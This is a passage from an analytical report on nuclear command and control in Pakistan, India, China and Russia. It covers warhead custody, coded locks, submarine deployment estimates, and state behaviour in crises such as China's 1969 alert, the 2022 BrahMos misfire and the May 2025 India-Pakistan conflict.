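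Partial predelegation would settle that question if it included permission to fire. A commander cut off from headquarters could use that permission only if he already had the code or a way around the lock. Pakistan therefore cannot guarantee both that an isolated battery will fire and that nobody can fire without a code from the centre. Officials have promised the second, but the first would strengthen Pakistan's deterrent against a sudden attack.

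### From storage to a missile ready to fire

The table below shows the steps one Nasr warhead would go through in a crisis under Khan's first option, assuming that Pakistan stores its warheads in parts and that the locks work as he describes. The order of the middle steps is an inference, since Pakistan has not published its procedure.

| Step | What happens | Brake that comes off |
|---|---|---|
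| Peacetime | The SPD guards the warhead, and the launcher is in an army garrison | None |
| Decision to disperse | The NCA raises readiness, and the SPD releases the warhead | The need for a decision to release it |
| Assembly | Technicians join the nuclear core to the rest of the warhead | Storage in parts |
| Mating | Technicians attach the warhead to the missile | Separation from the launcher |
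| Move to the front | The battery drives to a hidden position within range of Indian forces | The protection of a guarded site |
| Order to fire | The NCA authorises use, and the SPD sends the code | The coded lock |
| Launch | Two or three people carry out the order together | The last one, the crew rule |

Pakistan loses most of its barriers to a launch in the first half of this sequence, before anyone has decided to use a nuclear weapon. After dispersal, the main barriers left are the code and the crew's obedience. Leaders might therefore underestimate the decision to disperse if they see it as a precaution that commits them to nothing. Reversing the dispersal would also be slow and risky, because soldiers would have to bring armed missiles back from the front during a war and take them apart.

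Khan warns that an adversary could use the deployment as an excuse to strike first. If Indian aircraft began hunting for Nasr launchers, the crews would come under attack when the fewest controls on launch remained.

An example with invented figures shows why the timing of the code matters. Suppose a launcher is 30 kilometres behind the front when an Indian armoured column breaks through and advances at 15 kilometres an hour. The column would reach the launcher in two hours. If the NCA needed an hour to meet and decide, and the order and code took another half hour to arrive, the crew would have 30 minutes left to fire. A longer debate or a jammed radio would use up that margin. The crew could gain time by retreating, but a commander planning for such a battle would want the code beforehand.

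The lock still helps if the battery doesn't fire. India couldn't quickly use a locked warhead it captured, so the crew would have one less reason to launch before the column arrived. But Pakistan would still lose the weapon and the chance to use Nasr as intended. A commander who mainly wanted to deny India a working bomb could wait for orders, while one who believed that only a nuclear explosion would stop the advance would have a motive to force the lock.

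## India's divided custody and its move towards mated weapons

Pakistan's army has custody of the country's nuclear warheads, whereas India reportedly kept complete warheads away from its armed forces. Two civilian organisations each held part of every warhead, while the army, navy and air force had only the missiles and aircraft. New missiles and submarines are making this arrangement hard to maintain, and India may now have put about 12 complete weapons on a submarine.

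### Three organisations for one weapon

*Command and Control of Nuclear Weapons in India* (Ramana and Borja, 2019) describes how the division reportedly worked. The Department of Atomic Energy, which runs the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, held the fissile cores, the plutonium at the centre of each warhead. The Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), the government agency that designs India's missiles, held the firing assemblies, which set off the cores. The armed forces held the delivery systems.

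India has not published its procedure, but using a weapon would have required roughly these steps:

1. The national leadership authorises the release of the parts.
2. The Department of Atomic Energy sends the core, and the DRDO sends the firing assembly.
3. Technicians put the two together to make a warhead.
4. They mate the warhead to a missile or load it onto an aircraft.
5. The leadership orders the military unit to fire.

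Ashley Tellis, whom Ramana and Borja quote, concluded that none of the three organisations could launch a weapon alone, because none had all the parts. A disloyal Indian general would therefore have needed accomplices in two civilian agencies. In China, by contrast, the warhead custodians and the missile crews belong to the same service, and in Pakistan the army runs the division that guards the warheads.

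The arrangement made retaliation less certain, since all three organisations had to deliver their parts after an enemy attack. If each had a hypothetical 90 per cent chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance of getting a working weapon would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent. India could accept this more easily than Pakistan because it planned to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation, which could wait for hours or days.

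### Why civilians kept the weapons from the military

Ramana and Borja attribute India's system to a long rivalry between civilian authorities and the military. Civilians largely excluded officers from nuclear decisions until at least 1998. The political scientist Gaurav Kampani, whom they quote, says officers apparently did not know exactly how many weapons India might have or how it would use them. Civilians wrote detailed instructions instead.

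According to Kampani's book *India's Nuclear Proliferation Policy*, the prime minister formally authorised work on a usable weapon only in the spring of 1989. The following winter, during a crisis over Kashmir, Pakistan's foreign minister made what Indian leaders took to be a veiled nuclear threat. By then, India's scientists had not yet shown their prototype to the air force.

But India's leaders may have kept the generals out more from fear that anyone who knew about the nuclear programme might reveal it than from distrust of the military. Kampani, in *New Delhi's Long Nuclear Journey*, attributes their exclusion to secrecy, which he traces to a fear that foreign governments would press India to give up the programme. He finds that India could not reliably deliver a nuclear weapon until 1994–95, and that its leaders did not make the weapons militarily operational until 1999.

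Both explanations fit the years before May 1998, when India tested nuclear weapons and declared itself a nuclear-armed state. Fear of discovery explains much less after that. If divided custody continued, distrust of the military is a better explanation, and so is the scientific agencies' interest in keeping their role. Vipin Narang, also quoted by Ramana and Borja, wrote in 2013 that scientists and technical bureaucracies still drove India's nuclear posture, and that the prime minister's office imposed too little discipline on them.

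Civilian control was also less complete than the custody rules suggest. V. S. Arunachalam, a former head of the DRDO, told Stephen Rosen, a Harvard political scientist, that after a nuclear attack on New Delhi a certain theatre commander would go to a safe, take out a book and follow its instructions step by step. The commander may therefore have had predelegated authority to retaliate, but he would still have needed the scientists to supply a warhead.

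### From the prime minister to the Strategic Forces Command

In January 2003 the government announced that it had set up a Nuclear Command Authority with two councils. The prime minister chairs the Political Council, whose members include the defence, home and external affairs ministers. The Executive Council, chaired by the prime minister's national security adviser, advises the Political Council and carries out its directives. Its members include the three service chiefs and the head of the Strategic Forces Command.

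The Strategic Forces Command manages the arsenal. It has staff from all three services, as well as civilian experts from the atomic energy establishment and the DRDO. Its commander reports both to the Chiefs of Staff Committee, a military body, and to the national security adviser. This should make it harder for the generals to prepare weapons without the prime minister's office finding out.

India's official texts differ on who can order nuclear use. A 1999 draft doctrine gave the authority to the prime minister or "designated successor(s)". The 2003 announcement made the Political Council the only body that could authorise use. Under the armed forces' 2017 Joint Doctrine, the council decides nuclear issues, but the prime minister alone makes the final decision to use the weapons. These differences would matter most if the prime minister were dead or out of contact, because it is unclear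 whether one successor or a group of surviving ministers would then decide.

Shyam Saran, a retired diplomat who had chaired the government's National Security Advisory Board, said in 2013 that an alternate command authority would take over if the normal hierarchy stopped working. He did not name its members. He also described regular drills for responding to a surprise attack, but Ramana and Borja report that the Political Council and Executive Council seldom meet. Officers and officials may therefore have practised the procedure more than the ministers who would have to decide.

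The Joint Doctrine also states that the Strategic Forces Command "controls all of India's nuclear warheads and delivery systems", which is hard to reconcile with civilians holding the cores and firing assemblies. India may have transferred the warheads to the command by 2017, or "controls" may refer to operational planning and orders, with civilian staff still guarding the parts. The services had an interest in describing their role broadly, so the doctrine's wording alone is weak evidence that divided custody had ended.

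### What is known about codes and locks

Saran said that a two-person rule applies to access to India's nuclear armaments and delivery systems. Much less is public about codes. In July 1998 the magazine India Today reported that the government had arranged to send agreed codes over several separate channels, so that the force with the weapons would know an order was authentic. These codes would authorise the use of the weapons rather than physically unlock them.

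Ramana and Borja mention no Indian permissive action link (PAL) and no unblocking code. South Asian Voices says only that India "may" use PALs to keep political authority over deployed weapons. A State Department spokesperson said in 2005 that the United States was ready to help India with command and control, but Ramana and Borja found no confirmation that India received any such technology. The offer could also have concerned communications equipment rather than PALs.

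India had less need for locks while it stored the plutonium cores apart from the warheads, because a warhead can't produce a nuclear explosion without its core. Once technicians install the cores, India needs another safeguard against an unauthorised launch. Indian engineers could probably build one, but there is no public evidence that they have.

Officials and officers told Narang that India still had "highly centralized procedural control". If they meant this literally, India relies on rules about who may give an order and who must be present. Such rules would be enough only while the weapons were kept disassembled. But the officials may have chosen a vague phrase to avoid discussing locks.

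### How canisters undo divided custody

India has begun to store some missiles in canisters, sealed tubes that protect a missile from the weather and make it easier to transport. Some canisters can also serve as launch tubes. According to South Asian Voices, this shortens launch preparation from hours to minutes.

The warhead is at the front of the missile, inside the canister. Adding it later would presumably mean opening the canister, attaching the warhead, checking the missile and resealing the canister, possibly during a crisis. Installing the complete warhead before the canister is first sealed would be much easier, but the two civilian agencies would then have to give up their parts of the warhead for as long as the canister stayed closed.

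Canisters do not require this. China's DF-31A and DF-41 mobile missiles also travel in canisters, yet China is still believed to store most of its warheads separately. India could keep loaded canisters in depots under civilian guard, leaving the armed forces with launchers but no missiles. This would preserve some separation, but the two civilian agencies would not have to agree on each warhead.

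The Indian strategist Bharat Karnad has argued that missiles in sealed canisters are "ready-to-fire weapons" that would let India launch on warning, or even strike first if it learned that an enemy was about to attack. His argument concerns what canisters make possible and does not show that India has loaded them. Short flight times would also make launch on warning against Pakistan very difficult, even with the two Israeli-made Green Pine warning radars India reportedly has.

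Loaded canisters might be more useful for protecting the force than for launching quickly. A launcher with a complete missile can leave its base and hide at once, without waiting for a core and a firing assembly to arrive from two other places. India would get this benefit even if it never intended to launch quickly.

### Submarines need complete weapons

India's submarines, like China's, must leave port with complete weapons if they are to retaliate after an attack. The two civilian agencies would therefore have to release the weapon parts they hold before any crisis began.

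General K. Sundarji, who later became India's army chief, wrote in 1984 that land-based missiles could be connected reliably to a command network, whereas missile submarines posed "serious problems". By 2013 India had begun to prepare for these problems. Saran disclosed that a new Strategic Armament Safety Authority would review the procedures for storing and transferring nuclear weapons, including those for submarines.

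Keeping complete weapons at sea also brings back a risk of accidents that storage largely avoids. One website that Ramana and Borja cite lists 46 accidents since 1981 involving India's Jaguar aircraft, a type that can deliver nuclear bombs. These accidents do not endanger nuclear bombs that are in storage. Ramana and Borja also cite a newspaper report that an accident in 2017 crippled INS Arihant, India's first missile submarine. A similar accident would be far more serious with nuclear warheads on board.

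Kristensen and Korda give these details of the fleet:

| Submarine | Status in 2026 | Missile tubes | Intended load |
|---|---|---|---|
| INS Arihant | In service | 4 | Up to 12 K-15 missiles |
| INS Arighaat | In service | 4 | 4 K-4 missiles |
| INS Aridhaman | Reportedly commissioned in April | 8 | 8 K-4 missiles |
| INS Arisudan | Expected to enter service in 2027 | 8 | 8 K-4 missiles |

The Arms Control Association's *India Commissions Third Ballistic Missile Submarine* (2026) dates INS Aridhaman's commissioning to 3 April, based on Indian media reports that cited defence and security sources. The government did not officially announce it, although the defence minister praised the submarine on social media that day. The association considers three operational submarines a crucial threshold for India. With three, a navy can try to keep one at sea while the others are under repair or preparing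 for patrol.

But Aridhaman probably didn't add any mated warheads when it entered service. The K-4 missile, which has a range of 3,500 kilometres, was still in testing. Arighaat has launched it twice, most recently in December 2025, and Kristensen and Korda expect India to deploy it in 2027. Until then, Arihant's K-15 appears to be India's only operational submarine missile. Its range is about 700 kilometres, so it could not reach any of China's largest cities from the Bay of Bengal.

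India might therefore have a stronger reason to keep loaded submarines at sea once the K-4 is ready. But a patrol might carry fewer warheads than it could now. With one warhead per missile, Aridhaman would carry eight, while Arihant can carry up to 12.

### The estimate of 12 deployed warheads

Kristensen and Korda, writing for SIPRI, estimate that India had about 190 warheads in January 2026. They think it may have started deploying about 12 of these, or 6 per cent, on one submarine that makes occasional patrols. They attach "considerable uncertainty" to this figure.

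Arihant can carry at most 12 K-15 missiles, so the figure of 12 appears to be the submarine's capacity rather than a count of observed warheads. The published reasoning is also indirect. Kristensen and Korda point to canisters and submarine patrols as signs that India could be moving towards mating some warheads in peacetime.

Kristensen and Korda had made almost the same argument two years earlier in *Indian nuclear forces*, using nearly identical wording about canisters and patrols in their assessment for January 2024. Yet according to India's World, every SIPRI yearbook before 2026 counted the whole Indian arsenal as stored. They may have learned something new in 2025 or become more confident about the same evidence, but they do not explain which in their chapter.

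The estimate for India is less well supported than the similar one for China, which relied partly on American official sources. Kristensen and Korda cite no comparable government source for India, and India's defence ministry has not confirmed that any warheads are deployed.

A September 2026 assessment by the Federation of American Scientists also put the total at about 190 warheads, with more than 160 for operational launchers, according to The Week's *How big is India's nuclear arsenal* (2026). Hindustan Times' *India's nuclear arsenal estimated at 190 warheads, including 30 for new missiles* (2026) adds that the rest are for missiles still in production. Kristensen wrote this assessment and co-wrote SIPRI's, so the matching totals are not independent confirmation.

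The assessment also shows how uncertain the estimated total of 190 warheads is. India had produced an estimated 730 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium by the start of 2026, give or take 170 kilograms, which is enough for 140 to 225 warheads at four kilograms each. The central figure would make about 182, slightly fewer than 190, and Kristensen thinks India has probably kept some plutonium in reserve. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how many launchers India has and how many warheads analysts think it would build for them.

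### A new posture, or an inference from hardware?

Some Indian commentators see the SIPRI estimate as evidence of a major change. In *Unpacking India's Evolving Nuclear Strategy Amidst Regional Threats*, Chopra (2026) calls the reported deployment a significant departure from decades of storing warheads and delivery systems separately. Chopra, a retired air marshal, cites SIPRI for the deployment, so his article adds a military interpretation but no new evidence.

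India has strategic reasons to keep some weapons mated in peacetime. South Asian Voices describes a chain in which China builds up its forces against the United States, India responds to China, and Pakistan responds to India. It also argues that after the conflict of May 2025, India might doubt that separately stored weapons would be ready in time if another crisis escalated quickly. These reasons make it plausible that India already keeps weapons mated, but they would apply equally if it were still only preparing to.

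In *Understanding SIPRI's Assessment of India's Nuclear Forces*, Parekh (2026), a research intern at an Indian defence think tank, argues that India has not made a major policy shift. Parekh says loaded missile tubes are a technical requirement for any submarine patrol meant to deter. In Parekh's view, India has moved from low to medium readiness without changing its doctrine, and most of its warheads remain in storage.

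This is a reasonable argument about policy, but Parekh accepts that technicians mate the warheads before a patrol. If so, the crew has complete weapons in peacetime, and neither the Department of Atomic Energy nor the DRDO can withhold a part. India could therefore lose this check on part of its force without changing its doctrine.

A more basic objection is that the submarine might not have carried nuclear warheads. Parekh is right that a patrol with empty tubes would be useless for retaliation, but navies also send submarines to sea to train crews, test communications and practise hiding. India has been building this part of its force slowly, and an early patrol could have served these purposes without warheads.

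The evidence for canisters is weaker still. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) reported that India appeared to be "pre-mating" some warheads with missiles in canisters. But in their 2026 SIPRI estimate, Kristensen and Korda, who helped write that study, count only warheads on the submarine as possibly deployed. They assign up to 24 warheads to the Agni-V, a long-range land-based missile, but count none of these as deployed.

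India has therefore built weapons that make divided custody difficult, and it has probably prepared procedures for putting complete weapons on submarines. It is plausible that Arihant has carried nuclear warheads on at least one patrol. The evidence is not enough to conclude that India now routinely keeps complete weapons at sea, or that it has abandoned divided custody for the rest of its arsenal.

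### Does "segmented" control describe India?

South Asian Voices calls its proposed hybrid type a "Segmented-Delegative Assertive Control System". Under this system, political leaders keep tight control of nuclear decisions, but some parts of the force have limited delegated authority, or the physical ability to launch if an enemy tries to kill the leadership. Examples include India's missile submarines and China's forces for an early warning counterstrike.

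If 12 Indian warheads are on a submarine and 178 are in storage, we learn little about what the submarine's crew could do by calling the whole country "assertive". But the proposal treats delegated authority and physical ability as alternatives, although a crew may have one without the other, as in Pakistan's case.

What a submarine's crew could do depends on whether it has warheads on board and where the codes are:

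| Warheads on board? | Technical lock | What the crew could do without an order |
|---|---|---|
| No | Any or none | Nothing |
| Yes | The code stays ashore until leaders order a launch | Nothing, unless it could defeat the lock |
| Yes | The code is on board, but several officers must cooperate to use it | Launch if enough of them agreed |
| Yes | None | Launch if enough of the crew cooperated |

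Only the last two cases give the crew the physical ability to launch. South Asian Voices says that PALs may preserve political authority, but if the leaders keep the codes ashore, the crew lacks the independent ability that the new category is supposed to describe. Outsiders don't know which case applies to India.

South Asian Voices also argues that a submarine must have some predelegated authority or physical ability to launch after a nuclear attack on the country. This is true of a submarine that has permanently lost contact with every surviving leader. But Saran said India had radiation-hardened communications and the alternate command authority, which should make such a loss of contact less likely. How well these would survive a war is unknown, but they give India an alternative to letting the crew decide.

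The Chinese example has a similar weakness, since China could prepare its silo missiles for rapid launch while still leaving the final order to the Central Military Commission.

Arceneaux's test of when lower units gain the ability to fire also works for separate parts of a force. Indian warheads in divided storage would still be under assertive control, while a submarine on peacetime patrol with complete weapons and all the necessary codes would be under delegative control. "Segmented" is a useful word for this mixture, but the evidence does not yet show that India has such an arrangement.

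South Asian Voices adds that if India and China deployed all their warheads in peacetime, their systems would count as delegative. That doesn't follow either. India could put complete weapons on every submarine and in every canister without letting the crews fire them, as Russia does with its silo missiles, as long as it had effective locks and kept the codes elsewhere.

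## How these states responded when their nuclear forces were hit or threatened

Most of what outsiders know about custody and codes describes peacetime. Four episodes, none of which involved the use of a nuclear weapon, show how governments behaved under pressure: China's alert in 1969, an Indian missile that landed in Pakistan in 2022, the India-Pakistan conflict of May 2025, and Ukraine's attacks on Russian radars and bombers in 2024 and 2025.

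### China, 1969: an alert without Mao's approval

The crisis began on 2 March 1969, when about 300 Chinese soldiers who had hidden overnight on the disputed river island of Zhenbao opened fire on Soviet border guards. A study by CNA, an American research organisation, concludes that Mao Zedong wanted to deter Soviet aggression. Soviet leaders instead decided that China had become more dangerous. After a larger battle on 15 March, they put their strategic missile forces in the Far East on alert for several days, and Soviet radio began telling Chinese listeners, in Mandarin, how powerful Soviet nuclear rockets were.

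Chinese leaders were not very worried at first. In April Premier Zhou Enlai called the Soviet moves "an empty show of strength". They changed their minds in August, after Soviet troops killed 38 Chinese soldiers in an ambush on the Xinjiang border. Soviet officials had also been asking foreign governments how they would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. The National Security Archive has published the American record of one such conversation, between a KGB officer and a State Department official. On 27 August the director of the CIA told reporters about similar Soviet approaches to Eastern European governments, and China ordered war preparations the same day.

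China knew about the Soviet build-up and inquiries, but not whether the Soviet Union had decided to attack. Its leaders wrongly expected an attack on 11 September, when the Soviet premier flew to Beijing for talks, then on China's National Day, 1 October, and then around 20 October, when a Soviet delegation was due to begin border negotiations. When nothing happened on the first two dates, they took this as a sign that the attack was still coming. Mao and his defence minister, Lin Biao, feared that the delegation's plane might carry nuclear weapons. Mao left for Wuhan and Lin for Suzhou, while senior officers moved to a hardened command post outside Beijing.

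On 18 October Lin issued what became known as the "No. 1 Order". One of its directives told the Second Artillery, China's missile force, to make "launching preparations". Lin had not obtained Mao's approval for the alert, but he insisted that Mao would have to personally approve any launch. Lin's staff sent the directive only to the force's headquarters. One aide warned that a single shot could start a world war and suggested adding words to limit the order. The directive also covered the DF-3, which was not yet operational, so Lin did not know exactly which weapons he had. He went to bed after the Soviet plane landed without incident.

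Mao kept the decision to fire, but Lin, his subordinate, raised the readiness of the nuclear force because of a false suspicion about an aeroplane. Lin was running the armed forces and may have thought he had the authority. China now requires its top leaders to approve alerts as well as launches. Getting their approval quickly would have been difficult in 1969, because they had just scattered to protect themselves from a decapitation strike.

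Cunningham dates this alert to 17 October and says there is very little reliable information about Lin's intentions or what the nuclear units did. Lewis and Xue maintain that the order explicitly covered the missile force. Wu points out that China's operational missile, the DF-2, could not reach a Soviet city. The CIA estimated that China had fewer than ten DF-2s and a handful of bombers. Lin may have wanted mainly to save the missiles from a first strike, since the rest of the order told commanders to disperse tanks, aircraft and artillery.

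It is also unclear how close the Soviet Union came to attacking. CNA found no evidence that Soviet leaders seriously considered a nuclear strike, though they may have given more thought to bombing China's nuclear sites with conventional weapons. In its warnings to Moscow, China mainly threatened a long ground war. Mao had told a visitor in November 1968 that China had too few weapons to count as a nuclear country.

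### The BrahMos misfire of March 2022

On 9 March 2022 the Indian air force accidentally fired an unarmed missile into Pakistan. It was a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia. It hit neither civilians nor a military target, and Pakistan did not fire back, according to Kimball's *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*.

The air force later explained the cause to the Delhi High Court, as reported in Samaa TV's *IAF admits this failure behind accidental BrahMos missile firing into Pakistan*. A mobile launcher was about to travel by road for an inspection. The convoy commander should have made sure crews had disconnected the "combat connectors" of every missile on board, but some remained attached to a junction box. In August 2022 the air force blamed three officers for not following standard procedures and dismissed them, according to the defence publisher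 Janes.

One of the three, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, challenged his dismissal in court. He said that he could not have stopped the launch, and that two other officers had overridden safety messages and ignored a bright red warning about firing a live weapon. The Pakistani analyst Atia Ali Kazmi, who recounts his petition, doubts that the launch was an accident. But an officer could have launched the missile unintentionally by clicking through the warnings during an inspection, and India had no evident reason to fire a single unarmed missile at Pakistan.

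India did not explain the launch until 11 March (DW, *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan*, 2022), after Pakistan's military had made it public. For two days, Pakistan knew that a missile had crossed the border and crashed, but had no official explanation of why. Norway had at least tried to warn Russia before the rocket launch that caused the 1995 alarm.

Pakistan protested and took the matter to the United Nations. There is no public evidence that it convened its National Command Authority (NCA) or raised the readiness of its nuclear forces. It had little reason to do either, because a single missile had come down harmlessly when the two countries were not in a crisis. However, the Indian government's lawyer told the court in March 2023 that the launch could have led to war, according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike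 Situation*.

The type of missile could have caused confusion. A Pakistani official described BrahMos as nuclear-capable, whereas Kristensen and Korda call the missile India launched conventional. If the same accident had happened during the May 2025 fighting, Pakistani officers would have had to treat it as an attack.

The misfire also showed that people could get past India's own controls, which included a procedure and, by Sharma's account, on-screen warnings. Most Indian warheads are probably in storage, so this does not mean that a nuclear missile could leave its launcher as easily. But the same mistake with a complete nuclear weapon in a sealed canister would be far more dangerous.

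### May 2025: strikes near Pakistan's nuclear headquarters

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck what it described as terrorist sites in Pakistan, and the two sides attacked each other with missiles, drones and artillery until a ceasefire on the evening of 10 May. *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026) calls the conflict their most severe military confrontation since the 1971 war.

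India's strikes reached 11 Pakistani military installations, according to The Week's *Did BrahMos attack on Nur Khan set off nuclear alarms in Pakistan* (2025). The most sensitive was Nur Khan, an air base in Rawalpindi just over a mile from the Strategic Plans Division (SPD), which guards Pakistan's warheads. BusinessWorld reported that an official who visited the base the next day told reporters the attack had destroyed two roofs and hit a refuelling plane's hangar while the plane was in the air. It also reported a senior Indian officer's claim that India had hit an operations command centre, and quoted Pakistan's foreign minister as saying that the attack "left us with no option but to retaliate".

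South Asian Voices reports that India hit air and missile bases suspected of housing or supporting nuclear weapons. The strikes do not show that India was trying to destroy those weapons, because air bases also have conventional uses. Nur Khan's refuelling planes, for example, helped Pakistani fighters stay in the air. There were also many false claims about the conflict, including some about attacks on nuclear sites. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) describes the amount of misinformation as unprecedented.

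Pakistan's military may have had only 30 to 45 seconds to decide whether the BrahMos missile flying towards Nur Khan carried a nuclear warhead, according to Rana Sanaullah, an aide to Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif. At nearly a kilometre a second, the missile would have covered about 30 to 40 kilometres in that time. Sanaullah wanted to portray India as reckless, and he did not explain how anyone could have told a nuclear warhead from a conventional one. But the risk of misjudging such an attack is real. Clary told reporters that Pakistan may have perceived the strike on Nur Khan as more dangerous than India intended.

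Pakistan's warheads were in storage, so it could not have fired one in reply within 45 seconds, even if its officers had badly misread the incoming missile. There is no public evidence that it had already assembled or dispersed any warheads.

On 10 May Pakistan's military said that Sharif had called on the NCA to meet, but later that day Defence Minister Khawaja Asif told a Pakistani television channel that it had not met and had no meeting scheduled, according to Malay Mail's *Pakistan’s defence minister rejects claims of nuclear discussions after military operation* (2025). He also called the nuclear option "a very distant possibility", as quoted in To Vima's *India-Pakistan clash intensifies as missiles fly, nuclear meeting ruled out*.

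Later accounts still differ in emphasis. *Stability under Pressure* (Rabia Akhtar, 2026) argues that Pakistan chose not to convene the NCA, to keep the crisis conventional. A month later, South Asian Voices mentions Sharif's call for a meeting as a reaction to the strikes on the bases. Both can be right if Sharif called the meeting and then dropped it. The military may also have announced a meeting that the civilian ministers had not agreed to, or the government may have wanted the news to frighten other countries into intervening.

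An earlier crisis makes this last explanation plausible. In February 2019 India bombed a site inside Pakistan, and the NCA met the next day. Pakistan's military spokesman told reporters, "I hope you know what the National Command Authority means". *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia* (Yusuf and Zeb, 2026) interprets such meetings as broad gestures of resolve. It describes the United States as a principal audience for Pakistan's signals, because Pakistan expects the United States to restrain India.

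In 2025 American officials were already involved. Vice President Vance had spoken to India's prime minister on 9 May, and the strike on Nur Khan made senior officials especially concerned, according to the Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*. News of an NCA meeting would have added to their alarm, and Asif's denial would have shown them that Pakistan still had itself under control. No document or witness has confirmed that anyone planned the news and the denial to have these effects.

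The meeting may matter less than the argument about it suggests, because a meeting does not move warheads. An SPD order to release warheads would be a better sign that Pakistan was preparing for nuclear use. Yusuf and Zeb find no public evidence that Pakistan began such preparations in any of the crises they examine, from 2001 to 2025. Yusuf was Pakistan's national security adviser until 2022, so he knows more about the system than most writers, but he has an interest in presenting it as responsible.

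### Ukraine's attacks on Russian radars and bombers

In May 2024 Ukrainian drones attacked two of the radar stations Russia uses to detect incoming nuclear missiles. The first was near Armavir in southern Russia, where satellite images showed damage to a radar building. The second was near Orsk, close to Kazakhstan and well over 1,000 kilometres from the front. American officials privately told Ukraine they were concerned that Russia might think its ability to detect an American attack was in danger. Ukrainian officials replied that Russia also used the radars to watch Ukrainian military activity.

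Ukraine attacked Russian bombers on 1 June 2025. Its security service had hidden drones in lorries and driven them close to air bases deep inside Russia, including one in Siberia and one in the Arctic. The targets included Tu-95s, which can carry nuclear cruise missiles and had been firing conventional ones at Ukraine. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, but American officials estimated that it had hit about 20 and destroyed about ten. Russia's defence ministry admitted that several aircraft had caught fire, and a deputy foreign minister later said they had been damaged but not destroyed.

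Russia had much better information than China had in 1969 or Pakistan during the strike on Nur Khan. It knew who had attacked, could see that the weapons were small conventional drones, and could count its losses within hours. President Putin told President Trump on 4 June that Russia would have to respond. Two nights later Russia fired hundreds of drones and dozens of missiles at Kyiv and other cities, and its defence ministry called this a response to Ukrainian "terrorist acts". Russia had been carrying out large attacks of this kind for months, so it is hard to tell how much of this one was retaliation.

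Russia is not known to have put its nuclear forces on alert after either attack. It was holding an exercise with non-strategic nuclear weapons when the drones hit Armavir, but it had announced this on 6 May, more than two weeks earlier, so the exercise was not a response to the attack.

The attacks did not threaten Russia's ability to retaliate. Russia keeps nuclear weapons off its bombers in peacetime, and its silo missiles and submarines were not hit. Russia still had satellites and other radars to detect an attack, though the damage at Armavir could have weakened its coverage to the south. Russia and Ukraine still disagree about how many bombers Russia lost. Outsiders do not know how long the damaged radar was out of action, or whether any Russian leader proposed a nuclear response.

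### Brakes or unwillingness?

A brake explains restraint only if it stopped or delayed someone who wanted to use a nuclear weapon or was about to use one by mistake. The public record of these four episodes contains no such case.

| Episode | How soon the state could have used a nuclear weapon | Likeliest reason it did not |
|---|---|---|
| China, 1969 | Unclear, and its missiles could not reach a Soviet city | The attack it feared never came |
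| Pakistan, 2022 | Probably hours or longer, with its warheads in storage | One missile landed harmlessly in a calm period |
| Pakistan, 2025 | Probably hours or longer, unless it had already assembled weapons | It could reply with conventional weapons, and a ceasefire followed within a day |
| Russia, 2024–25 | Minutes, using silo missiles | It could reply with conventional weapons, and its deterrent was intact |

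Russia is the most informative case. Neither storage nor codes would have delayed a valid order to fire its silo missiles, so its leaders chose to hold back. Pakistan, which stores its warheads separately, also held back. Since the two countries behaved similarly despite very different safeguards, the simpler explanation is that neither was willing to use nuclear weapons, although two cases are not enough to be confident.

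Leaders had good reasons to be unwilling to use nuclear weapons. Akhtar argues that the better Pakistan can respond with conventional weapons, the less pressure it feels to invoke nuclear ones. Pakistan acted on this idea after the conflict by announcing a separate army command for conventional missiles. Russia could also punish Ukraine without nuclear weapons, and had been doing so for more than three years.

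McClafferty, who interviewed 30 experts, former diplomats and former military personnel from India and Pakistan, likewise concluded that both sides had seen little incentive to use nuclear weapons first and had thought they could control escalation. That confidence also made them more willing to take risks with conventional weapons. However, she interviewed them after a ceasefire, when it was easy to believe that the crisis had been under control. In *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, the former Indian diplomat Rakesh Sood observes that India and Pakistan tend to manipulate nuclear fears through rhetoric rather than by raising alert levels.

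Brakes on nuclear use may still have helped without leaving evidence that they did. For example, they may have spared Pakistani officers from having to decide within seconds how to respond to the strike on Nur Khan air base. But keeping warheads in storage may have made the conflict more likely to spread. If Indian planners believed that Pakistan would need hours to prepare a nuclear weapon, they might have felt safer bombing its air bases.

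In 1969, the rule that Mao had to approve a launch could have mattered a great deal. If the Soviet plane had crashed near Beijing, missile officers who had orders to prepare for launch and had heard that an attack was coming might have mistaken the explosion for the start of the war. They would then have needed permission from Mao, who was in another city. No such crash happened, so it is unknown whether they would have waited for his permission.

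### How much four episodes can tell us

Four cases are too few to show how dangerous such episodes are. If each had, for illustration, an independent one-in-five chance of leading to nuclear use, the chance of getting through all four without it would be 0.8 to the power of 4, or about 41 per cent. The record is therefore compatible with a risk that most people would consider intolerable, and also with a risk close to zero.

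Governments also keep alerts secret. Much of what outsiders know about the Chinese alert comes from memoirs, including one that Lin's secretary published in 1989, twenty years after the alert. If Pakistan moved warheads in May 2025, or Russia raised the readiness of some missiles that June, the public might not learn of it until the 2040s. Yusuf and Zeb mention public talk of unusual movement around Pakistan's nuclear sites in May 2002, along with unconfirmed reports of missile movements, and these accounts are still unresolved. American intelligence agencies probably know more, but they publish what they see only when it suits their government.

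The attacks were limited. They damaged a radar building, some roofs and a hangar, and destroyed perhaps ten bombers. The missile that landed in Pakistan in 2022 carried no explosive. None of these incidents came close to disarming a nuclear state or killing its leaders, and in 2025 both Pakistan and Russia could see that within a day. Their restraint is good evidence of how they would respond to similar attacks, but weaker evidence for larger ones.

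None of these states is known to have believed that it was losing its nuclear deterrent. China came closest in 1969, because its leaders expected an attack on their nuclear sites and capital. That is the only one of the four cases with a known nuclear alert. But China's force was too weak for its leaders to depend on, so the case does not show how a state that relied on its nuclear weapons would act if it thought it was about to lose them. Such a state would have much less reason to wait than Russia had in June 2025, whether the danger came from bombs, a cyberattack or an AI-related strike that damaged its command network.

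## What each arrangement prevents, and when each government says it would use nuclear weapons

Russia and Pakistan both refrained from using nuclear weapons when attacked, despite having very different controls over them. The table below compares the four systems on an ordinary day in 2026. Most of the entries for China, Pakistan and India are estimates or inferences.

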